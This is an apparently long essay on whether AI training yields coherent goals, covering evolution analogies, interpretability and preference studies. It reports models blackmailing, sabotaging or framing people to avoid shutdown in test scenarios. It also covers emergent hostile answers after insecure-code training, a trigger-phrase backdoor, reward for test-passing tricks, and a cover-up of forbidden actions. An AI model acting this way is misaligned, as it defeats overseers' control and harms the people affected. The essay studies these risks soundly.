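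Engineers who use gradient descent can plan, although the algorithm itself doesn't, since each step depends only on the slope at the current weights. Zack Davis (2024) gives an example in *The Standard Analogy*, an imagined dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Very deep networks were hard to train because their error landscape was full of tiny mountains. Engineers made the landscape smoother by adding connections that skip some layers, whereas no one could do this for the climber stuck on the lower peak.

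Planners can still be surprised, as Doomimir shows with examples from selective breeding. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of limiting their breeding. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia replies that such results surprise breeders who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for, and that people have also bred loyal dogs.

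### A compact disc and a brain

Evolution can change a brain only by way of the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so holds 2 bits, which gives

$$3\times10^9 \times 2 = 6\times10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 0.75 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

*Lost in translation* compares the amount of information in the genome to the contents of an old compact disc. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, estimates how much information a full list of the brain's connections would require. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least $10^{14}$ connections. Picking out one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, so the list would need about $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits. That is over 600,000 times what the genome could hold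 even if it encoded nothing else. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome has ample room to specify every connection.

In a mammal, then, genes can only supply rules for growing the wiring. The simplest is that each neuron connects to its nearest neighbours. Such rules can still pass on complicated behaviour. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. When mothers of one species raise pups of the other, the pups still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

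Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, imitated this compression with artificial networks. A small "genome" network with about 2,000 weights generated the roughly 600,000 weights of a network for reading handwritten digits. Without further training, the larger network read 94% of new digits correctly, compared with 98% after full ordinary training and 10% for guessing. With about 1,000-fold compression, the score was still 79%. The experiment shows that a small genome doesn't by itself rule out inborn skills or, presumably, inborn drives. It can't show how much our genes convey, because the human cortex would need compression of 100,000-fold or more.

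### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope (2022) bases his main objection in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (artificial general intelligence) on this difference in levels. Evolution could influence people's values only through the learning process and innate rewards that shard theory describes, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the weights that produce an AI's behaviour. Pope argues that if we already know how someone learns, what their brain rewards and what they have experienced, we learn nothing more about their values from knowing how evolution built them.

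Peralice similarly argues that evolution produces a type of organism, while training produces one particular AI. The AI equivalent of evolution would be trying to make an AI helpful only by choosing its network layout and training settings. We could reasonably expect that to fail, but nobody is attempting it.

Pope also argues that evolution had almost no chance of making people value genetic fitness. Selection needs variation, and the concept of fitness is too recent for our ancestors to have differed in how much they cared about it. If so, evolution's failure is weak evidence about whether training can instill goals that a learner can understand.

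In the comments on Pope's essay, Wei Dai suggested more pessimistically that evolution produced desires for food and sex because fitness itself was too hard a target, even with millions of years of attempts. Nora Belrose replied that food and sex are easy to learn to value because feedback on them comes quickly and often, while the results for fitness arrive mostly after death. On her account, an AI should easily learn to value anything that training rewards promptly. That would make it easier to teach an AI to value writing pleasant answers than to value improving people's lives, because a human rater can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant to read but may need years to find out whether it improved someone's life.

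What most animals learn is lost when they die. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates the size of this loss. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution makes one. Humans can pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The "sharp left turn" in his title is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many fields and its developers' safety methods stop working. Some people expect it because human abilities grew so suddenly. Pope thinks culture explains the human case, and that AI developers have no similar body of wasted learning to start using.

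Pope also uses this to reinterpret the taste for sugar, describing each person as a fresh training run with roughly the old learning rules and new experiences. For a child who grows up with ice cream, it is part of the training. Pessimists often describe modern people as creatures that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another, but nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. An AI with fixed weights, however, applies what it learned in training to new situations. That may well go wrong, but according to Pope the history of human appetites is not an example of it.

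### Old parts, chosen data and human writing

Evolution often leaves old parts alone because newer ones depend on them. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so it can revise an old part and everything built on it at the same time. So there is less reason to expect a network to have new behaviours built on top of old ones that were left unchanged.

Training still depends somewhat on its history. When Shuvaev and colleagues used their digit-reading "genome" to start a network for recognising clothing, the network learned slightly more slowly than one with random starting weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. In another test, they reused layers from a network trained to recognise images such as cats and aeroplanes. Reusing the first two layers helped a new network learn to read house numbers, but reusing the last two made it do worse than starting from scratch. These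 were small networks learning to sort pictures, so the results show path dependence in skills and not in goals.

Developers can also choose what a network learns from, and change it if they dislike the result. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia blames the odd assortment of human drives on sparse feedback, because the only feedback in natural selection is which genes spread. Developers can compare a network's outputs with billions of examples of what they want. Pope argues that optimising with full access to the weights gives better control than selecting from the outside, even if nobody understands how the network works. Still, developers can only correct what they notice, and more examples won't help where raters can't tell good answers from bad ones.

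Language models also begin by learning from human writing. Simplicia thinks this gives them much of their ability by copying the steps of human thought. Reward training then adjusts the result, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

$$\text{objective} = \text{average reward} - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before reward training, $\pi$ is the model after it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. If the original model would give a certain answer half the time, training it to always give that answer incurs a penalty of about $0.7\lambda$. If the original model would give the answer only once in a million times, the penalty is about $13.8\lambda$.

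The penalty therefore discourages bizarre ways of earning reward, and natural selection has no equivalent. The penalty does much less to discourage bad behaviour that is common in human writing, such as flattery.

### Training as a lifetime

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) instead compares the genome to the code that engineers write. In this comparison, the engineers' work corresponds to evolution, and training corresponds to learning within one lifetime.

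| In AI | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Natural selection | Learning from experience |
| Weights | Genes | Connections in the brain |
| Reward | Reproductive success | Innate rewards, such as sweetness |
| Engineers | No counterpart | Evolution |

Byrnes points out that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms, and he expects them to invent the ones that lead to AGI. Automated search is good at producing very complicated programs that take little compute to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles, but they take so much compute to run that testing millions of them would be impractical.

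Pope prefers the lifetime comparison partly because brains and large networks both have vast numbers of adjustable connections. It also offers more evidence, since researchers can watch people learn and there are billions of them with different experiences, whereas nobody knows exactly what selection favoured in our ancestors. In 2022 he roughly estimated that predictions of how an AI's values will relate to its training should give about 60% of the weight to human learning, about 4% to evolution, and the rest to fields such as economics and machine learning. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

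Two commenters thought he gave evolution too little weight. One observed that all humans have similar abilities, whereas evolution produced minds at many levels of ability, so evolution may be better evidence of how an AI could differ from its makers. The other objected to treating evolution as a single case, because it shaped the motives of many other animals too.

Zador thinks training does for a network what both evolution and learning do for an animal. A colt can walk within hours of birth, but a network usually starts with random weights and has to get everything from its data. One system he mentions trained on more than 10 million pairs of questions and answers. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would take almost four months to reach that number. Zador suggests "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate, or as inaccurate, a name for such training as "supervised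 learning". If he is right, neither comparison in the table fits completely.

### How much can one history prove?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) thinks Pope sets too strict a standard, because most historical comparisons involve different mechanisms and people still learn from them. Pope had compared evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because the insane space clowns in charge use landmines as hubcaps. He said other carmakers could learn nothing from this. Mowshowitz replied that if such a company had come to dominate the market, that would be a good reason to trust carmakers less.

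Pope also says that to repeat evolution's failure, developers would have to deliberately build one learner inside another, give the inner learner billions of times as much optimisation, and let it run without supervision. Mowshowitz objects that an inner learner could be dangerous even if nobody built it deliberately, and that it would need only to be better at the relevant tasks, not billions of times stronger. He is right about the danger in general, but Pope is describing only what it would take to fail for the same reasons as evolution.

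Mowshowitz is also not reassured by the idea that modern people are fresh training runs. If people want different things than their ancestors did because they learned from different experiences, values must depend heavily on the details of training. AI developers change those details with every generation of models, and they plan to train much more capable systems.

Last, Mowshowitz argues that if human abilities had grown slowly and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would take this as reassuring news about AI. Since the opposite happened, he reasons, it must be at least somewhat worrying. Pope replied that an observation supports a theory only if it would have been less likely if the theory were false. He thinks the particular way evolution works made the sudden rise in human abilities almost certain, whether or not other kinds of training tend to produce such jumps.

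Both can be right, as some invented numbers about goals show. Let $H$ be the theory that training processes in general produce agents with goals other than the intended one. Suppose that evolution had a 99% chance of producing people who don't pursue fitness if $H$ is true, and a 95% chance if it is false. Observing such people multiplies the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{0.99}{0.95} \approx 1.04.$$

Observing people who pursued fitness would have multiplied the odds by $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$. Mowshowitz is right that this outcome would have changed our minds a great deal, but the actual outcome should change them very little if it was nearly inevitable. The size of the change depends on how good Pope's reasons are for thinking that evolution could not have succeeded.

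### Rewards for results

Davis's character Simplicia says that a language model trained to predict text just predicts text, and Doomimir replies that its developers then trained it with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning that rewards results resembles natural selection more than learning from text does. A model might write thousands of words of reasoning and get a single score for whether its program passed the tests, so passing by a trick would also be rewarded.

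The resemblance is incomplete, because the next attempt starts from the adjusted weights and not from a newborn's blank memory. Still, Simplicia is confident partly because she assumes that developers use only a little reinforcement learning to steer abilities that came from human text. Since Davis wrote the dialogue, companies have come to rely much more on rewards for completing long tasks, so this part of her case is weaker now.

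Simplicia also argues that training for a particular result often produces it. Researchers who trained a network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, found that it had learned a real method for adding such numbers. Doomimir accepts this example but says the outcome depends on the task and on how the search for a solution works. He adds that our ancestors would have seemed to be pursuing genetic fitness quite well until their circumstances changed.

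Simplicia replies that aliens watching those ancestors could have predicted that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have predicted this, but thinks they would also foresee today's language models caring about things humans have no words for. Both therefore believe that a good enough observer could predict an agent's goals from its training. They disagree about whether human researchers are good enough, and about how accurate the predictions need to be.

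### What each comparison supports

If training is like evolution, it can produce an agent whose goals differ from what it was selected for. Peralice accepts this but thinks evolution can't support a much stronger conclusion. It doesn't follow that an AI will end up as far from its developers' aims as people are from genetic fitness, because a language model, unlike our ancestors, can have a concept of what it is being selected for.

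If training is like a lifetime, an AI's values should have much in common with what earned it rewards. Pope gives the example of someone who grew up loving dogs. That person probably wouldn't want a future without dogs, and wouldn't get rid of them after gaining great power. But people don't simply want whatever their brains reward, and an AI might likewise come to value things that went along with a high score rather than the score itself. Those things might or might not be what its developers intended.

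The lifetime comparison doesn't imply that an AI will pick up human values just by learning among humans. When a commenter asked Pope about a snake with human-level intelligence that grew up in human society, Pope expected it to value very different things from a person with the same experiences, because its innate rewards would be different.

Both comparisons suggest that an AI is likely to end up with a patchwork of proxies, since people also acquire one within a lifetime. Neither can show how far a particular AI's proxies are from what its developers wanted. Peralice likens relying on the evolution argument today to estimating one war's casualties from the average of all past wars, when almost any direct evidence about that war would be a better guide.

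## What do trained networks contain?

Researchers can get evidence about AI without comparing it to evolution, by looking inside trained networks and testing how they behave. Skills and values need separate tests, because a network could do arithmetic by a jumble of tricks and still pursue a single goal, or reason coherently and still have conflicting values.

### How a language model subtracts 68 from 226

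Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether language models do arithmetic by a general method, like the column addition children learn, or by remembering answers. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had been specially trained in arithmetic. The models had to complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any working.

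To find which components mattered, the team replaced one component's activity with its activity during a different sum, such as 21 + 17. If the model's answer then shifted from 158 towards 38, the component was important. In Llama3-8B, the components they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance on sums it could do. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for each operation.

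Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. The rules can produce the answer in combination. If one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers from 140 to 160, and a third favours numbers ending in 8, then 158 is the only number that all three favour.

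Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important neurons as implementing rules of this kind, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It did not fall to zero because other rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy on other sums fell less.

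Slightly more neurons were relevant to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they supported the correct answer more weakly, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. In saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training, the collection of rules grew gradually, and the team found no sign that it had replaced an earlier method.

Anthropic researchers found a similar mixture in Claude in 2025. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the answer was around 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

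These models treated a number such as 226 as a single unit of text. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model reading one digit at a time might learn something closer to column addition. Models can also write out their working, which lets them do sums they couldn't do in one step. A bag of heuristics therefore describes how a network produces a quick answer, but not everything it can work out.

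### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that this kind of disorder is common in trained networks. They call a network's representation "fractured" when the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms, each used in different contexts. It is "entangled" when features that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified, factored representation, which resembles a program that defines each function once and reuses it.

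Their main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and gives its colour, so researchers can display the activity of any neuron as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor chose favourites, and a program mutated the networks behind them to produce the next 15. The researchers gave the second network the same layout, started it from random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull.

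The two skulls look identical, but the networks produce them very differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer, and different neurons handle the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. The trained network shows no symmetry until the final layer, and changing any of its weights distorts the face in a meaningless way.

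Marcus blames evolution for the mind's clumsiness, but here a kind of evolution produced the orderly design, while gradient descent produced the patchwork. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical before they looked like a face, and their descendants reused that symmetry, so building on old parts made this design more orderly.

The decisive difference may be the fixed target. In an earlier experiment, researchers used the same evolutionary program to reproduce specific Picbreeder images, with no people choosing between generations. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. Natural selection is like Picbreeder in having no fixed target, but it doesn't involve people who like symmetry choosing what survives.

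The evidence about large models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed to do the same for an ape's hand. Kumar and colleagues see these failures as signs that the models used separate procedures for what should be the same task.

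GPT-4 did not make GPT-3's counting mistake. It may have had a single procedure for counting, or it may have learned enough separate cases to hide the lack of one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show which is true, which makes their hypothesis hard to test in the models people use.

Researchers are now trying to produce tidier networks. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes an error term added during training to encourage the regular internal patterns seen in Picbreeder networks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that such networks are less likely to lose old skills when they learn new ones.

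### When training finds a general method

Some networks do learn a compact general method. The clock arithmetic that Simplicia mentions in Davis's dialogue is the best-known example. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer added numbers that wrap around at 113. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles using school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

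On an ordinary clock, 9 is an angle of 270 degrees and 5 is an angle of 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network has never seen.

Before it learned this method, the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. It began to get new sums right only after much more training, a delayed improvement that researchers call "grokking". In this experiment, grokking depended on a penalty for large weights, which favours one efficient method over thousands of memorised answers. Kumar and colleagues mention grokking as a way a fractured network might become unified, but nobody knows how often it happens in large models.

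*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports a more general tendency towards order in small transformers trained on artificial sequences that mixed several underlying processes. The researchers predicted how a network would represent these processes if it kept them apart, and the trained networks matched the prediction. The networks separated the processes early in training, even when this made them less accurate at predicting the next item. However, the researchers had built the sequences from separable parts, and human writing may not divide up so neatly.

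A full-sized model also shows some evidence of order. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who audited the neurons of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of the neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures.

This is stronger evidence against entanglement than against fracture. The neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 also has one clear function, but a model made of such neurons still lacks a general method for subtraction. A network can consist of parts with clear functions and still be a patchwork as a whole, as Marcus argued about the mind.

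### Ranking 500 outcomes

Researchers mostly study models' values by asking the models to choose between options. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question described two outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B".

The researchers wanted to know whether one utility function could explain all of a model's choices. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. No such function can exist for an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Because models don't always give the same answer twice, the team gave each outcome an average utility, $\mu$, and a variance, $\sigma^2$, and assumed that

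$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. If $x$ scores 1 higher than $y$ and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The more capable the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle like the one with tea, coffee and juice. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

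Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this if asked directly. Its choices also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These results count against the idea that a capable model's preferences are a hot mess. They don't show that the model has a single goal, because a utility function only represents an order of preference, and a patchwork of drives weighed on a common scale also produces such an order.

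### When the question changes the answer

The method also hides one kind of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose "A" would appear indifferent. This is a reasonable way to cancel out a bias towards the first option, but a model whose choices depend on the order of the options is less coherent than one that is indifferent. The questions also did not let models answer that two outcomes were equally good, or that lives in two countries mattered equally.

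Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2025 how much such details can matter when they tested claims that language models share the values of particular cultures. The models' answers changed a great deal with the format of the question. Agreement with a culture on one set of issues did not reliably predict agreement on others, and telling a model to answer from a certain cultural perspective had erratic effects. The experiments concerned cultural values rather than all 500 of Mazeika's outcomes, but they are a good reason to distrust any preference measured with only one kind of question.

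Asking for amounts instead of choices gives a stricter test. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate what a person would pay for things. A model that estimates someone would pay 25 dollars for a lamp and 10 for a mug should also estimate that they would pay 15 to swap the mug for the lamp. The answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarise. Because the models were judging a person's preferences, this shows that a model can reason inconsistently about value, but not that its own values conflict.

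Recent models still look orderly when they make simple choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to choices that seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, made about religion, animals, countries and policy. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had not used to fit them, and the lowest accuracy for any model on any topic was 88.9%. But these preferences did not work well as incentives.

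*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes similar gaps between answers and actions. Zhou and Ackerman found that using a model's preferences to improve its performance had no reliable effect. Another study found that different models reported almost identical values, agreeing far more than people do, but often behaved quite differently from what they had reported. The evidence for unified values is therefore stronger when a model only has to choose between descriptions than when it has to act.

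### A bad habit that spreads

Researchers can also test whether a model's values are connected by changing one and seeing what happens to the rest. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model gave none.

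The code alone did not cause this. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write it without becoming hostile. Without that context, training seems to have changed something more general than a coding habit, perhaps the model's representation of what sort of assistant it was meant to be.

This is hard to explain if a model's values are separate shards that respond only to the contexts in which they formed. Even so, about 80% of the answers to those questions were not misaligned, and Graham and colleagues found that models like this contradict themselves about their aims. Betley's team also trained a model with a trigger phrase in the examples that contained insecure code. That model misbehaved when the phrase was present but hardly ever without it. The effects of narrow training can therefore spread across subjects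 and still depend on context.

### Training a model not to blackmail

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether the same kind of spread could produce good behaviour. They used fictional scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of trials. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training and measured the average rate again. The amounts are in tokens (words or parts of words).

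| Extra training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the most surprising, because in those examples the AI only talks and the user has to decide what to do. Training on those examples also did best on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit.

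The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate rose to 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

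Byrnes advises developers to reward an AI for doing the right thing for the right reasons, and these results give that advice some support. But the reasons in the training examples were explanations written for a reader, and the researchers did not check whether the same reasons produced the model's decisions.

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with older models, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written at the same company seven months later, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

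The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training, on examples of good behaviour, generalised poorly. Apparently a model's values can be connected enough for the right lesson to generalise, but developers can't yet predict which lessons will.

### A goal or a character?

A model could behave consistently because it has an organised goal, or because it has learned to play a character whose traits go together in human writing. A character who secretly sabotages a customer's software is likely to be unpleasant in other ways too, so playing such a character would explain Betley's result even if the model had no goal of harming people.

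OpenAI researchers found direct evidence for this in 2025, when they examined the internal activity of models that had begun to misbehave after narrow training. One pattern of activity had become stronger, and in ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misbehaving model behave better.

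A model's behaviour can also depend on the name it is given. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story was called something other than Claude. They think that where its safety training had left gaps, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction usually does. An agent with a settled goal would have no reason to change its behaviour because of a name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think".

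Other findings from Mazeika and colleagues also fit the idea of a human-like character. The utilities of different companies' models became more alike as the models grew more capable, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training text. GPT-4o also discounted future money as people do, steeply at first and then more gently. People who discount this way may take $1,000 today over $1,100 next month, yet prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. An agent efficiently pursuing one goal would not reverse its preferences this way. If a model learns this pattern from human writing, it has copied part of the human patchwork without going through human evolution.

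Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. This finding could support either explanation. An agent with a goal would want to protect it, but most people also dislike the thought of losing their values, so a model imitating people might give the same answer. The researchers add that the finding doesn't mean today's models actively resist being changed.

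A learned character isn't necessarily safe, because a character can want power and pursue it cleverly. But it is likely to fail differently from an organised goal. A change of name or setting, or a few thousand bad examples, may replace it with another character, whereas an organised goal should survive such changes.

### Can anyone find the goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that this question has an objective answer. One way to detect a goal is to test whether assuming it helps predict behaviour. Researchers might conclude that a mouse in a maze wants cheese if that assumption predicts its moves well. But the same moves may fit a desire to get that piece of cheese, to get any cheese, to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so searching looks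 the same as wandering at random.

The other way is to look for goals in a network's weights. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a separate program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than guessing. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

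The experiment shows only that the program failed to read the information from a raw list of the network's weights. The information must be there, because the weights determine everything the network does, and anyone could recover it by running the network on examples of both tasks. Researchers usually have more success studying a network's activity while it works on a task.

In 2023 Turner and several colleagues studied a network trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout of the maze. The researchers found eleven channels, or groups of units, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity in those channels.

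That network had two goals that depended on context, much as shard theory would predict. Researchers could locate at least one of them, though it was spread redundantly over several channels. They knew what to look for because the cheese had a position on a map. A language model's goals, if it has any, may concern things as abstract as approval or honesty, and nobody knows in advance what to look for.

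Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team once aimed mainly to fully understand how networks work, but it now puts more effort into nearer-term tasks, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of trouble and tracing the causes of particular incidents.

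Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe AI agents in realistic simulations with other agents. Researchers could see whether an agent persists when blocked, or whether it follows the norms of those around it, without first deciding what it wants. This wouldn't show how the agent behaves in situations the simulation leaves out. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that simulations may become outdated, because people may use such agents in ways nobody has yet thought to simulate.

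## Does a patchwork of goals last as an agent becomes more capable?

A patchwork of goals could end in two ways. The goals might all survive but settle into fixed trade-offs, so that the agent chooses consistently among them. Or one goal might grow until the others no longer affect what the agent does. The best-known argument that capable agents become coherent supports only the first change, but it would take the second to produce the single-minded machine of the usual disaster scenario.

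### Paying to end up where it began

That argument uses an example called a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts each swap and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money.

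Decision theorists use the example to defend a rule against circular preferences. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent that follows this rule and meets a few other conditions chooses as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. Yudkowsky and others inferred that capable AI systems will come to look like utility maximisers, because agents that break the conditions waste resources and will either notice this and change or lose out to more consistent rivals.

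An agent can escape this particular trader more easily, by remembering that it started with A and refusing to pay for it again. An agent can also have several goals and still meet every condition. For example, someone who always weighs friendship, music and sleep in the same proportions can't be exploited this way either.

### When values merge

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes a more drastic change in *Value systematization*. An agent systematises its values when it comes to see them as special cases of a simpler value that covers more situations. For example, someone might care about their dog, their friends and the victims of a famine. If they come to see helping each of these as a case of reducing suffering, they will also start to care about farmed fish, which they had never thought about. The new value might even count against buying food for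 the dog, because the money could relieve more suffering elsewhere.

An AI trained to write working code, polite letters and accurate summaries might similarly come to treat all three as ways of winning approval. Ngo thinks this is the most plausible way for a very capable AI to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give it a reason to take over.

Conflicts between values could start the process. A person who believes in never lying and never betraying a secret has no way to decide what to do when a direct question forces them to break one rule. A deeper principle behind the two rules would settle which one to break. But people often follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, and many who claim to live by one principle do so inconsistently. An agent could also settle each conflict with a narrow rule, such as "secrets come first unless someone is in danger", and leave its other values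 unchanged. Ngo's account explains how a patchwork could turn into a single broad goal, but it doesn't show that greater ability makes this likely.

### The demand for long tasks

Commercial pressure may matter more than reflection. People want AI systems that can do many kinds of work and handle unexpected obstacles. Carlsmith considers this demand one of the strongest reasons to expect AI systems to reason explicitly about how to reach a goal.

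Inconsistency also makes an agent less likely to finish long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of drifting off task at each step and never recovers. It will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. To finish the longer task 37% of the time, it would have to drift at only 0.1% of steps. Developers therefore have good reason to train away the scattered errors that researchers studying the "hot mess" theory found in long tasks.

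This pressure applies within each task. A contractor can work single-mindedly on one client's roof on Monday and another's on Tuesday without having a larger goal that connects the two. Training on long tasks could produce an AI that works the same way. Training would give the AI goals that last beyond a task only if those goals helped it score better or arose as a side effect.

### Agents that no trader can exploit

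In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem proves that agents must maximise utility. Theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's show that an agent that meets certain conditions will act as if it maximises expected utility, but they don't show that an agent that breaks those conditions must choose an option that is worse, by its own standards, than another it had.

Thornley most doubts completeness, the condition that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent can also lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician may still be undecided after the law firm adds $100 to the salary. An indifferent person would then choose law, because any small improvement breaks a tie.

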